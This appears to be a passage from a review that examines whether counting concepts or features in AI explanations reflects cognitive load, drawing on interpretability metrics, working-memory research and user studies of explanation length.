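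As a remedy, De Santis and colleagues propose labelling each concept without regard to class, so that "red beak" can be present in any species, and keeping NCC low. When they changed VLG-CBM's labelling in this way (the modified version in the table above), its accuracy fell with both real and random names, and it again needed more concepts to be more accurate. M-CBM did better with real names than with random names at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the advantage had largely disappeared by 10.

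A low count helps only when the labelling is independent of class. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that even then a low count doesn't eliminate leakage, since models with random names remain far more accurate than chance (0.5% with 200 species). Reporting the accuracy with random names at the same count would be a useful check. If accuracy is no higher with real names, the explanation's wording isn't contributing anything.

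A model can also use sensible names for its concepts and still apply them to the wrong images. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, tested this on CUB, a dataset in which people labelled each photo for 312 attributes. One of their models used about six attributes per image, but only 18% of those were present according to the labels. Another used about twelve, and 53% were present. Counting attributes would favour the first model, although it got about one per image right and the second got about six. Within each method, though, using fewer concepts generally made a larger proportion of them correct.

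Panousis and Marcos also showed 50 people the concepts that various models had used and asked whether each model had classified the image correctly. Participants put more trust in models whose concepts were more often correct, with a correlation of 0.94. The correlation between trust and sparsity was 0.63, which was not statistically significant. The reported *p*-values imply that only eight models were compared, so sparsity may still have a moderate effect on trust. Trust is also not the same as ease of reading.

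### Concepts per image and per dataset

A count of five contributing concepts describes one decision, but the same model uses 271 concepts across CUB, and a person checking the model has to understand all of them. In *Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers*, Wang, Tan and Wang (2024) use "sparsity" for a small number of concepts per image and "parsimony" for a small total number, and argue that parsimony reduces the cognitive load of reading explanations.

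The paper that introduces PACE measures sparsity as the fraction of concepts with scores near zero, so a method with more concepts can score as sparser and still have more of them active. On a dataset of flower photographs, LIME scored 0.54 and PACE scored 0.48, but LIME had about 353 of its 768 units active and PACE had only 52 of 100.

How much the total matters probably depends on how many explanations someone reads. An applicant who gets one explanation never sees the other 266 concepts. An auditor who reads hundreds will see most of them, though each becomes familiar after a while. Ramaswamy and colleagues' user study suggested that a person can work with at most 32 concepts, and few of these models would stay within that limit across a whole dataset.

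Sharing a vocabulary between models might help. Rao and colleagues extract concepts from CLIP once and reuse them for several datasets, so a reader could learn one set of names for all of them. But that set contains 4,096 or 8,192 concepts, depending on the version of CLIP, and the table above suggests that five general-purpose concepts often aren't enough to identify a bird.

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead counts the individual units inside a network that respond to a nameable concept. It compares the regions of an image where a unit is most active with regions that people have labelled, and counts the unit as a detector if they overlap enough. A higher count is better here because it means that people can interpret more of the network. The count doesn't measure the length of an explanation, since a network with hundreds of detectors may use only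 a few of them for any one image. Rao and colleagues also warn that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so one name may not cover everything it does.

### Active features and description length

Researchers designed sparse autoencoders to separate these mixtures. They count the features active for each input, called L0, and often treat a low L0 as a sign that people will find the features interpretable. But L0 counts every feature with a non-zero activation, whether or not it affected the answer. In De Santis and colleagues' work on ImageNet, a set of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, an average of 39 autoencoder features were active per image. They built a concept model from those features, and its decisions could be explained with five contributing concepts out of the 2,572 in use.

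Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argue that L0 is incomplete because it ignores the size of the dictionary, which is the full set of features the autoencoder can use. They propose description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the explanation. Each active feature requires enough bits to give its strength and to identify it among all the others:

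description length ≲ L0 × (*B* + log₂ *D*)

Here *B* is the number of bits for the strength and *D* is the number of features in the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues apply this to the language model GPT-2, with *B* = 7, and compare an autoencoder with two extremes. The first sends the network's 768 internal values directly. The second has a separate dictionary entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so only one feature is active at a time.

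| Description | Active features | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal values | 768 | – | 5,376 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry per text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

The last row has the lowest L0, although a dictionary with a separate entry for every text explains nothing. The autoencoder has the shortest description. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row, apparently because they multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. Correcting this leaves the autoencoder ahead, but by a much smaller margin. The comparison also favours the autoencoder because, as they acknowledge, it reproduces the internal values only approximately.

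L0 can be too low, as an experiment with handwritten digits shows. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes to the same accuracy. Those with the fewest active features had learned something close to whole digits from the training set, and those with the most had learned small fragments. An autoencoder in between gave the shortest description, and its features resembled pen strokes that many digits share.

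Minimising L0 can also split concepts unnecessarily. Suppose half of all shapes are red and half are square, independently of each other. With one feature for "red" and one for "square", an average of one feature is active per shape. Replacing these two features with three, "red but not square", "square but not red" and "red square", lowers the average to 0.75, because no shape activates more than one. But the description gets longer, from 2 bits to 2.43. If 90% of red shapes were square, the three-feature version would need only 1.57 bits, and a separate feature for red squares would be worthwhile.

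A low L0 may have another drawback. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports that autoencoders with fewer active features tend to concentrate more of the activity in a few dominant ones, a pattern that held in 17 of 18 comparisons on GPT-2 Small. The dominant features were harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate each other, so a shorter list of concepts could consist of worse ones.

Description length is attractive because it combines sparsity and parsimony in one formula. With the same 7 bits for each concept's strength, five concepts from M-CBM's 271 would take about 75 bits, and five from a vocabulary of 8,192 would take 100. It is unclear whether the extra 25 bits correspond to any extra effort for the reader. A reader sees each concept's name and doesn't have to pick it out of a dictionary, so vocabulary size may matter only while the concepts are unfamiliar. Ayonrinde and colleagues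 suggest description length as a cheaper alternative to human ratings, but their experiments don't compare the two.

### What counts as one concept?

Adding up concepts makes sense only if people can understand them one at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues call this requirement independent additivity, meaning that the explanation of several features together should be the sum of their separate explanations. They point out that there are too many combinations of features for anyone to hold in working memory. The requirement fails when two features matter only in combination, as in the earlier example of a missing credit history and a large loan.

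The boundaries of a concept are partly a choice, even when the requirement holds. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes a way to represent each visual concept by a block of related dimensions instead of a single one. For the image model DINOv3, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. A concept with three active dimensions would add three to an ordinary L0 but only one to a count of blocks.

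The number of concepts also depends on which model labels the features. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with an open-source model on CUB, the new model gave many features such similar names that merging the duplicates left 195 concepts instead of 278. They used the same bird classifier and autoencoder both times.

The concepts in a single explanation can also differ greatly in difficulty. M-CBM's main reason for classifying one skin lesion as melanoma was "atypical irregular dark brown to black blotches with asymmetric borders and variegated pigmentation". This counts as one concept, and so does "blue-white veil", lower in the same list. The long name covers shape, colour, borders and pigmentation. Listing these separately would raise the count from one to at least four, but the reader would have nothing more to check. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid such names by deleting any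 concept longer than 30 characters, but a short name can still be unclear. For example, DN-CBM gave two reasons for classifying the same lesion, "magnesium" and "ted".

Some of the counted reasons are that a concept is absent, such as "NOT a red crest on the head". These made up 23% of the top five reasons in LF-CBM's explanations of the CUB photos, but fewer than 1% in VLG-CBM's. An absent crest adds as much to the count as a present one, but most birds lack a red crest, and Srivastava and colleagues consider such reasons less informative.

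Difficulty also depends on the reader. A dermatologist can probably recognise a blue-white veil at a glance and remember it as one chunk, while a patient may need to look up what it is and then find it in the photograph.

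## What is cognitive load, and how is it measured in someone reading an explanation?

Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on working memory, which holds and processes small amounts of information for a short time. The usual argument for counting features assumes that working memory is small and that every feature takes up some of it. Decades of experiments support the first assumption, but whether every feature takes up working memory depends on what readers already know and what they are trying to find out.

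### From seven items to four chunks

The figure of seven comes from Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). In the experiments he describes, participants heard a list at one item per second and repeated it back. They could recall about nine binary digits or five one-syllable English words. A word drawn from a list of 1,000 carries roughly ten times as much information as a binary digit, so if memory held a fixed amount of information, participants would have recalled only about one word. Miller concluded that the limit applies to chunks, which are familiar units of almost any size. This counts against using description length, which is measured in bits, to estimate how much a reader has to remember.

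Chunks grow with practice. Someone learning Morse code hears each dot and dash separately at first, then whole letters, and eventually words. The researcher Sidney Smith practiced renaming groups of binary digits (101 becomes 5, for example) until he could repeat about 40 digits. Twenty volunteers who had studied such schemes for only five or ten minutes also improved, but by less than Miller expected. He thought they were still translating one group when the next arrived.

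Miller suspected that the number seven recurred across different mental limits by coincidence, and he didn't propose it as a general limit on thought. People can also sort tones into about six classes without error and take in about six objects at a glance, but he called it "a fundamental mistake" to treat these limits as aspects of one process.

Later estimates are lower. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed experiments that stopped people from rehearsing or grouping the items, and found an average capacity of three to five chunks, with individuals ranging from two to six. He defines a chunk as a set of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly with the other chunks in use. The letters "fbicbsibmirs" are 12 items to most people, but only four to someone who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. Cowan also lists seven views that oppose a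 general limit of four, including the view that each task has its own limit, which he thought might be the default at the time.

Cowan also excludes tests in which the items stay visible during recall, because people can then empty their memory and refill it. He excludes tasks that require people to store and process items at the same time, too, which can be difficult with only three items. His estimate of four therefore applies to people who can't see the items during recall and have no other task. A loan applicant reading a letter can look back at the reasons, which should make things easier, but she may also be trying to work out what to do about them.

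### Intrinsic, extraneous and germane load

The educational psychologist John Sweller developed cognitive load theory to explain why some lessons are hard. The theory focuses more on how items relate than on how many there are. *Cognitive Load Theory, Learning Difficulty, and Instructional Design* (Sweller, 1994) divides load into intrinsic load, which comes from the material itself, and extraneous load, which comes from how the material is presented.

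Intrinsic load depends mainly on element interactivity, the extent to which a person has to consider the elements of the material together. A list of foreign nouns may take weeks to learn, but each noun makes sense alone, so Sweller gives it an interactivity of one. Turning *a*/*b* = *c* into *a* = *cb* is a much shorter task with an interactivity of five:

1. Multiply the left side by *b*.
2. Do the same to the right side.
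3. Write down the new equation, *ab*/*b* = *cb*.
4. Cancel the *b*'s on the left.
5. Write down the result, *a* = *cb*.

Each of these steps has little purpose without the others. The number of elements also depends on the learner. Someone who knows algebra handles the whole procedure as one element, while a student who doesn't know what multiplying *a*/*b* by *b* produces has to handle six.

Extraneous load often arises when people have to combine information from separate places. Sweller's example is a geometry diagram with the proof printed underneath, which makes students keep matching statements to angles. A lender would create the same problem by giving its reasons as "R04" and "R17" and defining the codes on another page. Repetition can also add load. Students with a fully labelled diagram of the blood circulation did worse when the page also described it in words. An explanation that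 lists both monthly income and annual salary might have a similar effect. In *Element Interactivity and Intrinsic, Extraneous, and Germane Cognitive Load* (2010), Sweller argues that element interactivity underlies extraneous load as well. The example of the codes fits this account because the applicant has to connect each code with its definition and its contribution.

Sweller expects better presentation to help mainly when the intrinsic load is high. If the elements are easy to learn separately, the total load may stay within people's capacity whatever the format. By the same reasoning, cutting a list of unrelated reasons from six to four might not measurably reduce the load, although it would save some reading.

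Later versions of the theory added germane load, the load from the work of learning itself, such as comparing examples and fitting them into what you already know. This addition is disputed. De Jong (2009), in *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design*, objects that the definition is close to circular, because researchers call load germane if it helps learning and extraneous if it doesn't. In one study, students who practised on varied problems reported a higher load and did better on new problems, and researchers inferred that the extra load must have been germane. In another, varied practice improved results without increasing reported load. The dispute matters for explanations because some of a reader's effort may be useful, such as the extra effort an auditor makes when she checks each reason against her own knowledge of lending instead of skimming the list.

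De Jong also doubts that element interactivity accounts for all intrinsic difficulty. Children found one version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks and pegs, much harder than another that took the same number of moves. Conflicting or uncertain relations between elements can also make material harder. An explanation in which some features raise the risk and others lower it may therefore take more effort than one of the same length in which all the features raise it or all lower it. Shares can't show this difference because they leave out each feature's sign.

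### Ten separate facts or four that interact

The psychologist Graeme Halford and his colleagues have tried to measure how many variables people can relate to one another at once. In *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* (1998), Halford, Wilson and Phillips define the load of a task by its most complex step. Counting the peas in a box takes many steps, but the load is low because no step requires much thought.

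Halford and colleagues illustrate rising load with the choice of a restaurant. If the choice depends only on how much money you have, you have to relate two variables, the money and the restaurant. If an important occasion makes you spend more, but mainly when you have plenty of money, there are three. If hunger also makes you extravagant, but only when you aren't really poor, there are four. Halford and colleagues put the limit for adults at roughly one relation between four variables. Since the restaurant is one of the four, the equivalent limit for an explanation would be three interacting features and the prediction.

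Halford and three colleagues tested the limit in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They asked 30 academics and graduate students who were used to reading this kind of data to complete written descriptions of bar charts. A description might say that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that this preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate. Harder problems added variables that changed the size of the difference. To keep the amount of material roughly constant, the researchers compared, for example, one four-way interaction with two three-way interactions.

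Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. *How much information is too much information?* (University of Queensland, 2005) includes this comment about the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". The experiment counts only the variables that affect the outcome, while the restaurant example also counts the outcome, so the limit for an explanation is either three or four interacting features.

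By this standard, the loan explanation with ten contributions is easy. "No credit history added 20 points" makes sense without the other nine rows, and an applicant who wants to know whether her steady job helped can look at that row alone. Even adding up all the contributions takes no more than a running total. Now suppose that another bank's model uses only four features, and that an explanation describes how they work together:

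*A large loan adds more risk for renters than for owners. That difference is greater among people with no credit history, and the increase is greater still among people without a steady job.*

The reader has to consider a particular applicant's housing, credit history and job at the same time to work out how much a large loan matters for her. This explanation has fewer than half as many features as the first one but is much harder to follow.

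A SHAP explanation of the second model would still be a list of four separate numbers, as easy to read as any other list of four. The reader would have difficulty only when trying to work out what a smaller loan would do, because the four numbers wouldn't contain the answer. The load therefore depends on what the reader wants to know as well as on the explanation.

### From a memory limit to a limit on features

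Written out in full, the argument from psychology to a maximum number of features goes roughly like this:

1. People can hold only about four chunks in working memory.
2. Each significant feature takes up one chunk.
3. To understand an explanation, people have to hold all its significant features in working memory at once.
4. People therefore can't fully understand an explanation with more than about four significant features.

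The limit of four chunks has good support, at least under Cowan's conditions. The other two premises are much weaker.

A feature can take up more or less than one chunk. Cowan cites research showing that expert chess players remember larger chunks than other players, but not more of them. Similarly, an experienced loan officer might read "no credit history", "rents her home" and "short time at current address" as one familiar pattern, a young person who has recently left home. For the applicant, "ratio of revolving debt to available credit" may take up several chunks before she has understood it. The same threshold count can therefore mean a light load for the officer and a heavy one for the applicant, depending on what each already knows. The attributions contain no information about that knowledge. *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity* treats the number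 of interacting elements as easy to count, but a person's knowledge as something researchers can only estimate from tests or a teacher's judgement.

The premise that readers must hold all the features in memory at once is the least plausible, because an explanation usually stays on the screen or page. Cowan describes people who learn to use their fingers to store some of the digits in a memory test, and a written list stores items better than fingers do. Memory span would matter more if a bank employee read the reasons aloud over the phone, or if an auditor had to compare two explanations on different screens.

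Keeping the material in view doesn't remove every limit, however. Participants in Halford's experiment were given the bar charts with the task and still failed with five variables. People reading a visible explanation don't have to remember the features, but they still have to relate them to one another. So the argument works best for explanations whose features interact, not for plain lists of attributions.

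The argument's conclusion also doesn't match the way researchers use the count. A memory limit would be a ceiling, so it might explain why six features are harder than four, but it wouldn't predict a similar difference between one and two, or between 30 and 40. Cowan reports that people become markedly slower or less accurate once a task requires them to hold more than about four items. If explanations worked the same way, effort would jump at around four features instead of rising by the same amount with each one.

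### Memory limits as design rules

Several recent papers use these findings to limit the length of an explanation. Koriche and colleagues justify short explanations by citing the limit of four or five interacting items, and they set a "cognitive size limit" of two features in their loan example. But the psychological limit applies to variables that people must consider together. Koriche and colleagues' explanations are sums, and a reader can consider the terms of a sum one at a time. A small limit may still be sensible for other reasons, such as saving the reader time.

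*Overlooked and Underutilized* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) argues that someone reading a table row with 500 columns soon exceeds the seven-item limit, because they have to read and evaluate the columns in sequence. But reading in sequence overloads memory only if the reader has to retain the columns. Reading 500 columns would take a lot of time and patience even for someone with unlimited memory.

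Their proposed remedy is to explain predictions with small groups of related features, which they expect readers to recognise as single concepts. Under Cowan's definition, this works only if the reader already associates the features with one another. A doctor probably associates fever, cough and a shadow on a chest X-ray. A borrower may not associate three columns that an algorithm has grouped, and would have to learn the connection. Cowan expects a chunk that someone forms on the spot to contain at most about four items, because the person has to hold them all in mind to connect them. The groups would therefore have to be small, at least for new readers.

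Ramaswamy and colleagues' suggested maximum of 32 concepts comes from a user study rather than a memory span, and is eight times Cowan's estimate. If people can work with 32 concepts, they must be looking at a few at a time or grouping them, which is further evidence that a limit on memory isn't a limit on the length of a visible explanation.

There are good reasons to keep explanations short that don't require any assumptions about the reader's memory or other traits. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) restrict one of their search methods to sets of at most two concepts. A vocabulary of 300 concepts has 44,850 possible pairs but nearly 4.5 million sets of three. They also found that the shortest explanations tended to apply to the most images.

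### How researchers measure load

Researchers have to measure whether a longer explanation increases cognitive load. No single measure is enough, because each of the common ones also responds to other things.

| Measure | What researchers record | What else can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | Seconds until the participant answers or moves on | Length of the text, caution, giving up early |
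| Errors | Wrong answers about the explanation or the model | Prior knowledge, guessing, a misleading explanation |
| Paas scale | One rating of mental effort | Wording, timing, what the participant compares it with |
| NASA-TLX | Ratings of six aspects of workload | Time pressure, frustration, the choice of weights |
| Second-task performance | Responses to, for example, an occasional tone during reading | How the participant divides attention |
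| Eye tracking | Where and how long the eyes rest, and often the size of the pupils | Layout, screen brightness, interest |
| EEG | Electrical activity at the scalp | Muscle movement, drowsiness |

Reading time mostly reflects the amount of material. The ten separate facts about the loan may well take longer to read than the description of four interacting features, even though the facts are easier at every point. Reading time therefore measures total work reasonably well but is a poor measure of the load at the most difficult moment.

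Performance on a second task can show when cognitive load is highest. Sweller describes experiments with problems such as "*a* is larger than *b*; *b* is larger than *c*; which is the largest?" The researchers predicted that load would be greatest when people combined the two statements, and second-task performance supported this. In a study of explanations, the same method could show whether people find it harder to read the features or to work out what they imply together. However, the second task also takes up some capacity, so participants aren't reading as they normally would.

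Eye tracking and EEG follow a participant from moment to moment without requiring an extra response. But someone may look at a feature for a long time because it is confusing or interesting, or because it has a long name. EEG has a similar problem, since researchers infer load from patterns of brain activity that also change with alertness. Both methods are more informative when the explanations being compared look alike, which is hard to arrange if one has four features and the other has twelve.

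The Paas scale is the simplest measure. In its original form, participants rate their mental effort from 1 ("very, very low") to 9 ("very, very high"). De Jong found versions with 5, 7, 10 and 100 points, and some that asked how difficult the material was instead of how much effort it took. Researchers have found that questions about difficulty and effort can produce opposite results. There is also no agreed meaning for a particular score. In one experiment, the most successful group rated its load at about 3 out of 7, while in another, the least successful group gave a rating of 2.5. Most studies ask only once, at the end, so a moderate overall rating can hide a short period of overload.

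The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, asks about six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well the participant thinks the task went. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, describe the full procedure. Participants rate each scale from 0 to 100. They also see all 15 possible pairs of scales and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose a scale becomes its weight:

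weighted score = sum of (weight × rating) / 15

Many researchers skip the pairs and take a plain average, known as the raw score. Suppose the loan applicant gives these answers after reading her explanation:

| Scale | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 |
| Effort | 60 | 4 |
| Performance (higher is worse) | 40 | 3 |
| Frustration | 20 | 2 |
| Time pressure | 10 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 0 | 0 |

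Her weighted score is 54, but her raw score for the same experience is only 35, because it counts physical demand and time pressure as much as mental demand. If the researchers leave out physical demand, as some do for tasks on a computer, the raw score rises to 42. In Pahr and Di Bartolomeo's own small survey, seven people completed the full version for a chart-reading task, and their average was 65 with weights and 52 without. Other comparisons have found the raw version more, less or equally sensitive, so neither version is clearly better, but researchers have to report which one they used.

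Researchers who evaluate explanations haven't agreed on common measures either. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 user studies of explanations from working AI systems. It reports that the field has several competing definitions of what to evaluate and how to measure it, and that most papers concentrate on understanding, trust and performance. When two studies get different results, it is therefore hard to tell whether their findings about the explanations conflict or whether they just measured different things.

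Measures can also disagree within a single study. De Jong lists 14 studies in which groups performed differently without reporting different loads, and two in which they reported different loads but performed equally well. Some researchers instead infer load from test scores, but this assumes the link between load and performance that they would need to test.

Such disagreements arise partly because load, which is what the task demands, differs from effort, which is what the person puts in. Halford warned that people whose capacity is exceeded may switch to a simpler version of the task that ignores some of the variables. A reader who finds an explanation too complicated might look only at the top feature, finish quickly and report little effort. Her reading time and rating would suggest that the explanation was easy, and only her errors would show that she found it hard.

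## Do people read more slowly and make more errors when an explanation has more parts?

People usually take longer over an explanation with more parts, but they don't always make more errors. Researchers have tested this with parts such as rules, newly defined terms, model weights, calculations and visual concepts, but they have seldom varied the number of features in an attribution. The threshold count measures that number, so most of the evidence about the count is indirect.

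### Rules for feeding aliens

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, tested explanations written as rules. They invented aliens with individual diets so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. In one question, an alien was coughing at the weekend. One rule defined "windy" as coughing or checking the news, and another recommended fruit and grains on a windy weekend. Participants had to judge whether the ingredients a supposed AI system suggested were consistent with the rules. A dictionary on the same screen listed which foods were grains, vegetables and so on.

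The researchers ran six experiments with 100 recruits each. They varied three aspects of the rules, and tested each aspect once with food and once with symptoms and drugs:

- **Length:** there were 2, 6 or 10 rules, which recommended up to 2 or 5 categories of food or drug each.
- **New concepts:** there were 1 to 5 concepts like "windy", which either had their own line or appeared in full wherever they applied.
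- **Repetition:** the facts about the alien appeared in the rules 1 to 5 times.

Participants answered 10 or 12 questions, with instructions to put accuracy first and speed second. The researchers excluded recruits who failed the practice questions, which left 70 to 88 people per experiment.

A year later, members of the same group ran a larger version, reported in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). They recruited 150 people per experiment, kept 52 to 70 of them, and added two tasks. In the simulation task, participants worked out a suitable recommendation themselves. In the counterfactual task, they decided whether changing one fact about the alien would make a suitable recommendation unsuitable, or the reverse.

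Both research groups timed only the correct answers. The table gives their estimates of the extra time in seconds, with an asterisk for effects that are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Change to the explanation | Narayanan and colleagues, food | Narayanan and colleagues, drugs | Lage and colleagues, food | Lage and colleagues, drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
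| One more rule | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0* | 1.2 |
| One more category per recommendation | 1.3* | 1.7* | 1.6* | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Concepts on their own lines instead of in full each time | 15.3 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more repetition | 2.4 | 2.1* | 0.9* | 1.9* |

Every change slowed people down, but by very different amounts. Going from two rules to ten added 26 to 30 seconds in the 2018 experiments and only 8 or 9 seconds in the 2019 ones. The questions, tasks and participants all differed, so it isn't clear why, but there is evidently no fixed cost per rule. (Lage and colleagues write that length had a statistically significant effect only in the food version, but the *p*-values they report show it only in the drug version.)

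Participants took longer to process a new concept than a new rule, partly because the researchers designed questions that required every new concept but let participants skim past rules that didn't apply. A threshold count includes significant features even when the reader can skip them.

The fourth row of the table is a greater problem for any measure based on size. Both formats contained the same concepts, but people were 8 to 15 seconds faster when each concept appeared in full where it applied, even though this made the lines longer. The researchers had expected separate definitions to save time, but people may have lost time looking them up, as with a lender's reason codes.

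In the length experiments, Lage and colleagues also found that people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer counterfactual questions than simulation questions, a bigger difference than adding eight rules made.

Participants mostly gave worse ratings to explanations that took them longer to use. In the earlier experiments, adding eight rules lowered the rating by 1.3 to 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. In the later experiments, where 5 meant "very hard to use", adding eight rules raised the rating by 0.4 points and adding four concepts raised it by 0.7 to 1.0. Lage and colleagues warn that these ratings may partly reflect pay, because online workers earn more per hour when they finish a task sooner.

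### Did accuracy fall too?

Narayanan and colleagues' results suggest that extra rules lowered accuracy, although they conclude that their changes had little effect on it. In the drug version, the effect of each extra rule on accuracy was −0.017, which was statistically significant even after the correction. They describe the analysis as a logistic regression, which would make this a tiny change in log-odds. But with fewer than 900 answers, such a small change couldn't have produced the *p*-value they report. The number is almost certainly a change in the probability of a correct answer, which would mean that going from two rules to ten lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. The equivalent drop for food was 9 points, which was not significant after the correction.

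But more concepts seemed to make people more accurate. On the same reading of the numbers, accuracy in the drug version rose by about 17 points as the number of new concepts went from one to five. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity make people think more slowly and carefully, in which case the extra seconds were a sign of useful effort.

Lage and colleagues found neither effect. They estimated that extra rules slightly raised accuracy. At the 95% level, eight more rules could have lowered it by at most about 4 points in the drug version and 10 in the food version, so the large fall in the earlier drug experiment may not be typical.

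Both designs made errors harder to detect. The instructions encouraged people to spend longer on difficult questions instead of guessing, and the practice questions screened out many of the people most likely to make mistakes. Lage and colleagues excluded more than half of their recruits. Loan applicants don't have to pass a test before they get an explanation, and they may not have the patience to spend another 20 seconds on it.

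Even so, accuracy varied with the type of question. According to estimates from the length experiments, someone with a 90% chance of answering a simulation question correctly would have only a 62% to 69% chance on a counterfactual question about rules of the same kind and length.

### Two weights or eight

A linear model adds up contributions, so it is closer to a feature attribution than a set of rules is. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested such models on 3,800 people in four experiments. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only its prediction.

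The design kept almost everything else constant. Everyone saw the same apartments and all eight facts about each one. The two models were about equally accurate, and their rounded predictions matched on the ordinary apartments. The researchers separately measured how well people could guess the model's prediction, how closely they followed it, and whether they noticed its mistakes.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw two weights made much smaller errors in guessing the model's prediction than everyone else. The test statistics imply that average errors were about 1.1 standard deviations larger with eight visible weights than with two. People who saw eight weights also did worse than people who saw none, by about 0.3 standard deviations. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, found similar differences of about 1.2 and 0.4 standard deviations.

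A pilot study for the third experiment suggests why two weights worked so well. Participants estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction, and those who had seen the two-feature model's weights on earlier apartments gave estimates closer to that prediction. They had apparently learned the weights and were applying them to new apartments, which would be much harder with eight weights.

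People who could better predict the model's output did not rely on it more. Those who saw a two-feature model with its weights shown made final estimates about as far from the model's predictions as those who saw an eight-feature model with its weights hidden. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated prices before and after seeing the model's prediction, and there was no significant difference between these two conditions in how far people moved toward it. The conditions differed in both the number of features and the visibility of the weights, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of either. In a later analysis of the first two experiments, people who saw eight weights made estimates that differed most from the model's predictions, which was a disadvantage because the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

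The researchers also included odd apartments, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The number of features had no strong effect. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-feature model, and visible weights still made people worse at correcting the price.

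A warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms removed this disadvantage. So did having people price every apartment before they saw the model, as in the third experiment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the weights drew attention away from the apartment, and that people who had just guessed the model's inflated price may have stayed close to it. Even a two-feature explanation, which any threshold count would score as simple, can apparently distract the reader.

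These results come from online workers making one kind of decision with one kind of model. The researchers also point out that the two models differed in more than their number of features. For example, the eight-feature model subtracted money for additional rooms, which may have looked like an error. Some of the difficulty people had with the eight-feature model may therefore have come from that weight.

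### Counting calculations

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) counts the operations, such as multiplications and comparisons, that a computer performs to get from the input to the prediction. In its example of a decision tree with two inputs, one case takes five branches and 17 operations, while another takes ten branches and 32 operations. Both cases involve the same two features, so their feature counts would be the same.

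The researchers asked 1,000 people to work through three models by hand: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The worksheets for the logistic regression and the network had blanks for each multiplication and sum. Participants then had to say what the model would predict if one input changed slightly, without blanks to fill in. The analysis covers the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried to answer correctly.

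| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

For the neural network, people's answers about the changed input were barely better than chance, since guessing would get each question right 50% of the time and both right 25% of the time. People took longer as the number of operations rose, and some spent over half an hour on a neural network.

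The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Slack and colleagues write in the abstract that accuracy falls as operations increase, but within each type of model they found a clear trend only for decision trees. The neural networks needed more operations than any of the logistic regressions, so people's lower accuracy on them could come from the number of operations or from the type of model. The number of operations also varied fairly little within each of these two types, which makes a trend harder to detect.

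Simulating a model by hand is more demanding than reading an attribution, because someone who reads "no credit history: +20 points" doesn't have to calculate the 20. Operation counts are therefore most relevant to people who have to check a calculation, such as a defence lawyer verifying a client's risk score.

### Where the limit of 32 concepts comes from

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) suggested the maximum of 32 concepts in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They divided 125 online workers into four groups. Three groups saw photographs of scenes with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, such as "bed" or "sofa", and marked each concept as present or absent. Software used these marks to calculate a score for each of four possible scenes, and participants chose the scene they thought the model had predicted. The fourth group saw ten example images for each scene instead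 of concepts.

| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognised, of those present | Correct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

The correct predictions in the concept groups come from the scene with the highest score according to each participant's marks. Guessing would give 25%.

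Participants took longer when there were more concepts because they had to make a decision about each one, but the time per concept fell from 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts to 1.4 with 32. They may have become more efficient or less careful, and the fall in recognition suggests that at least some were less careful. However, recognition may also have fallen because the concepts added to longer lists were harder to spot.

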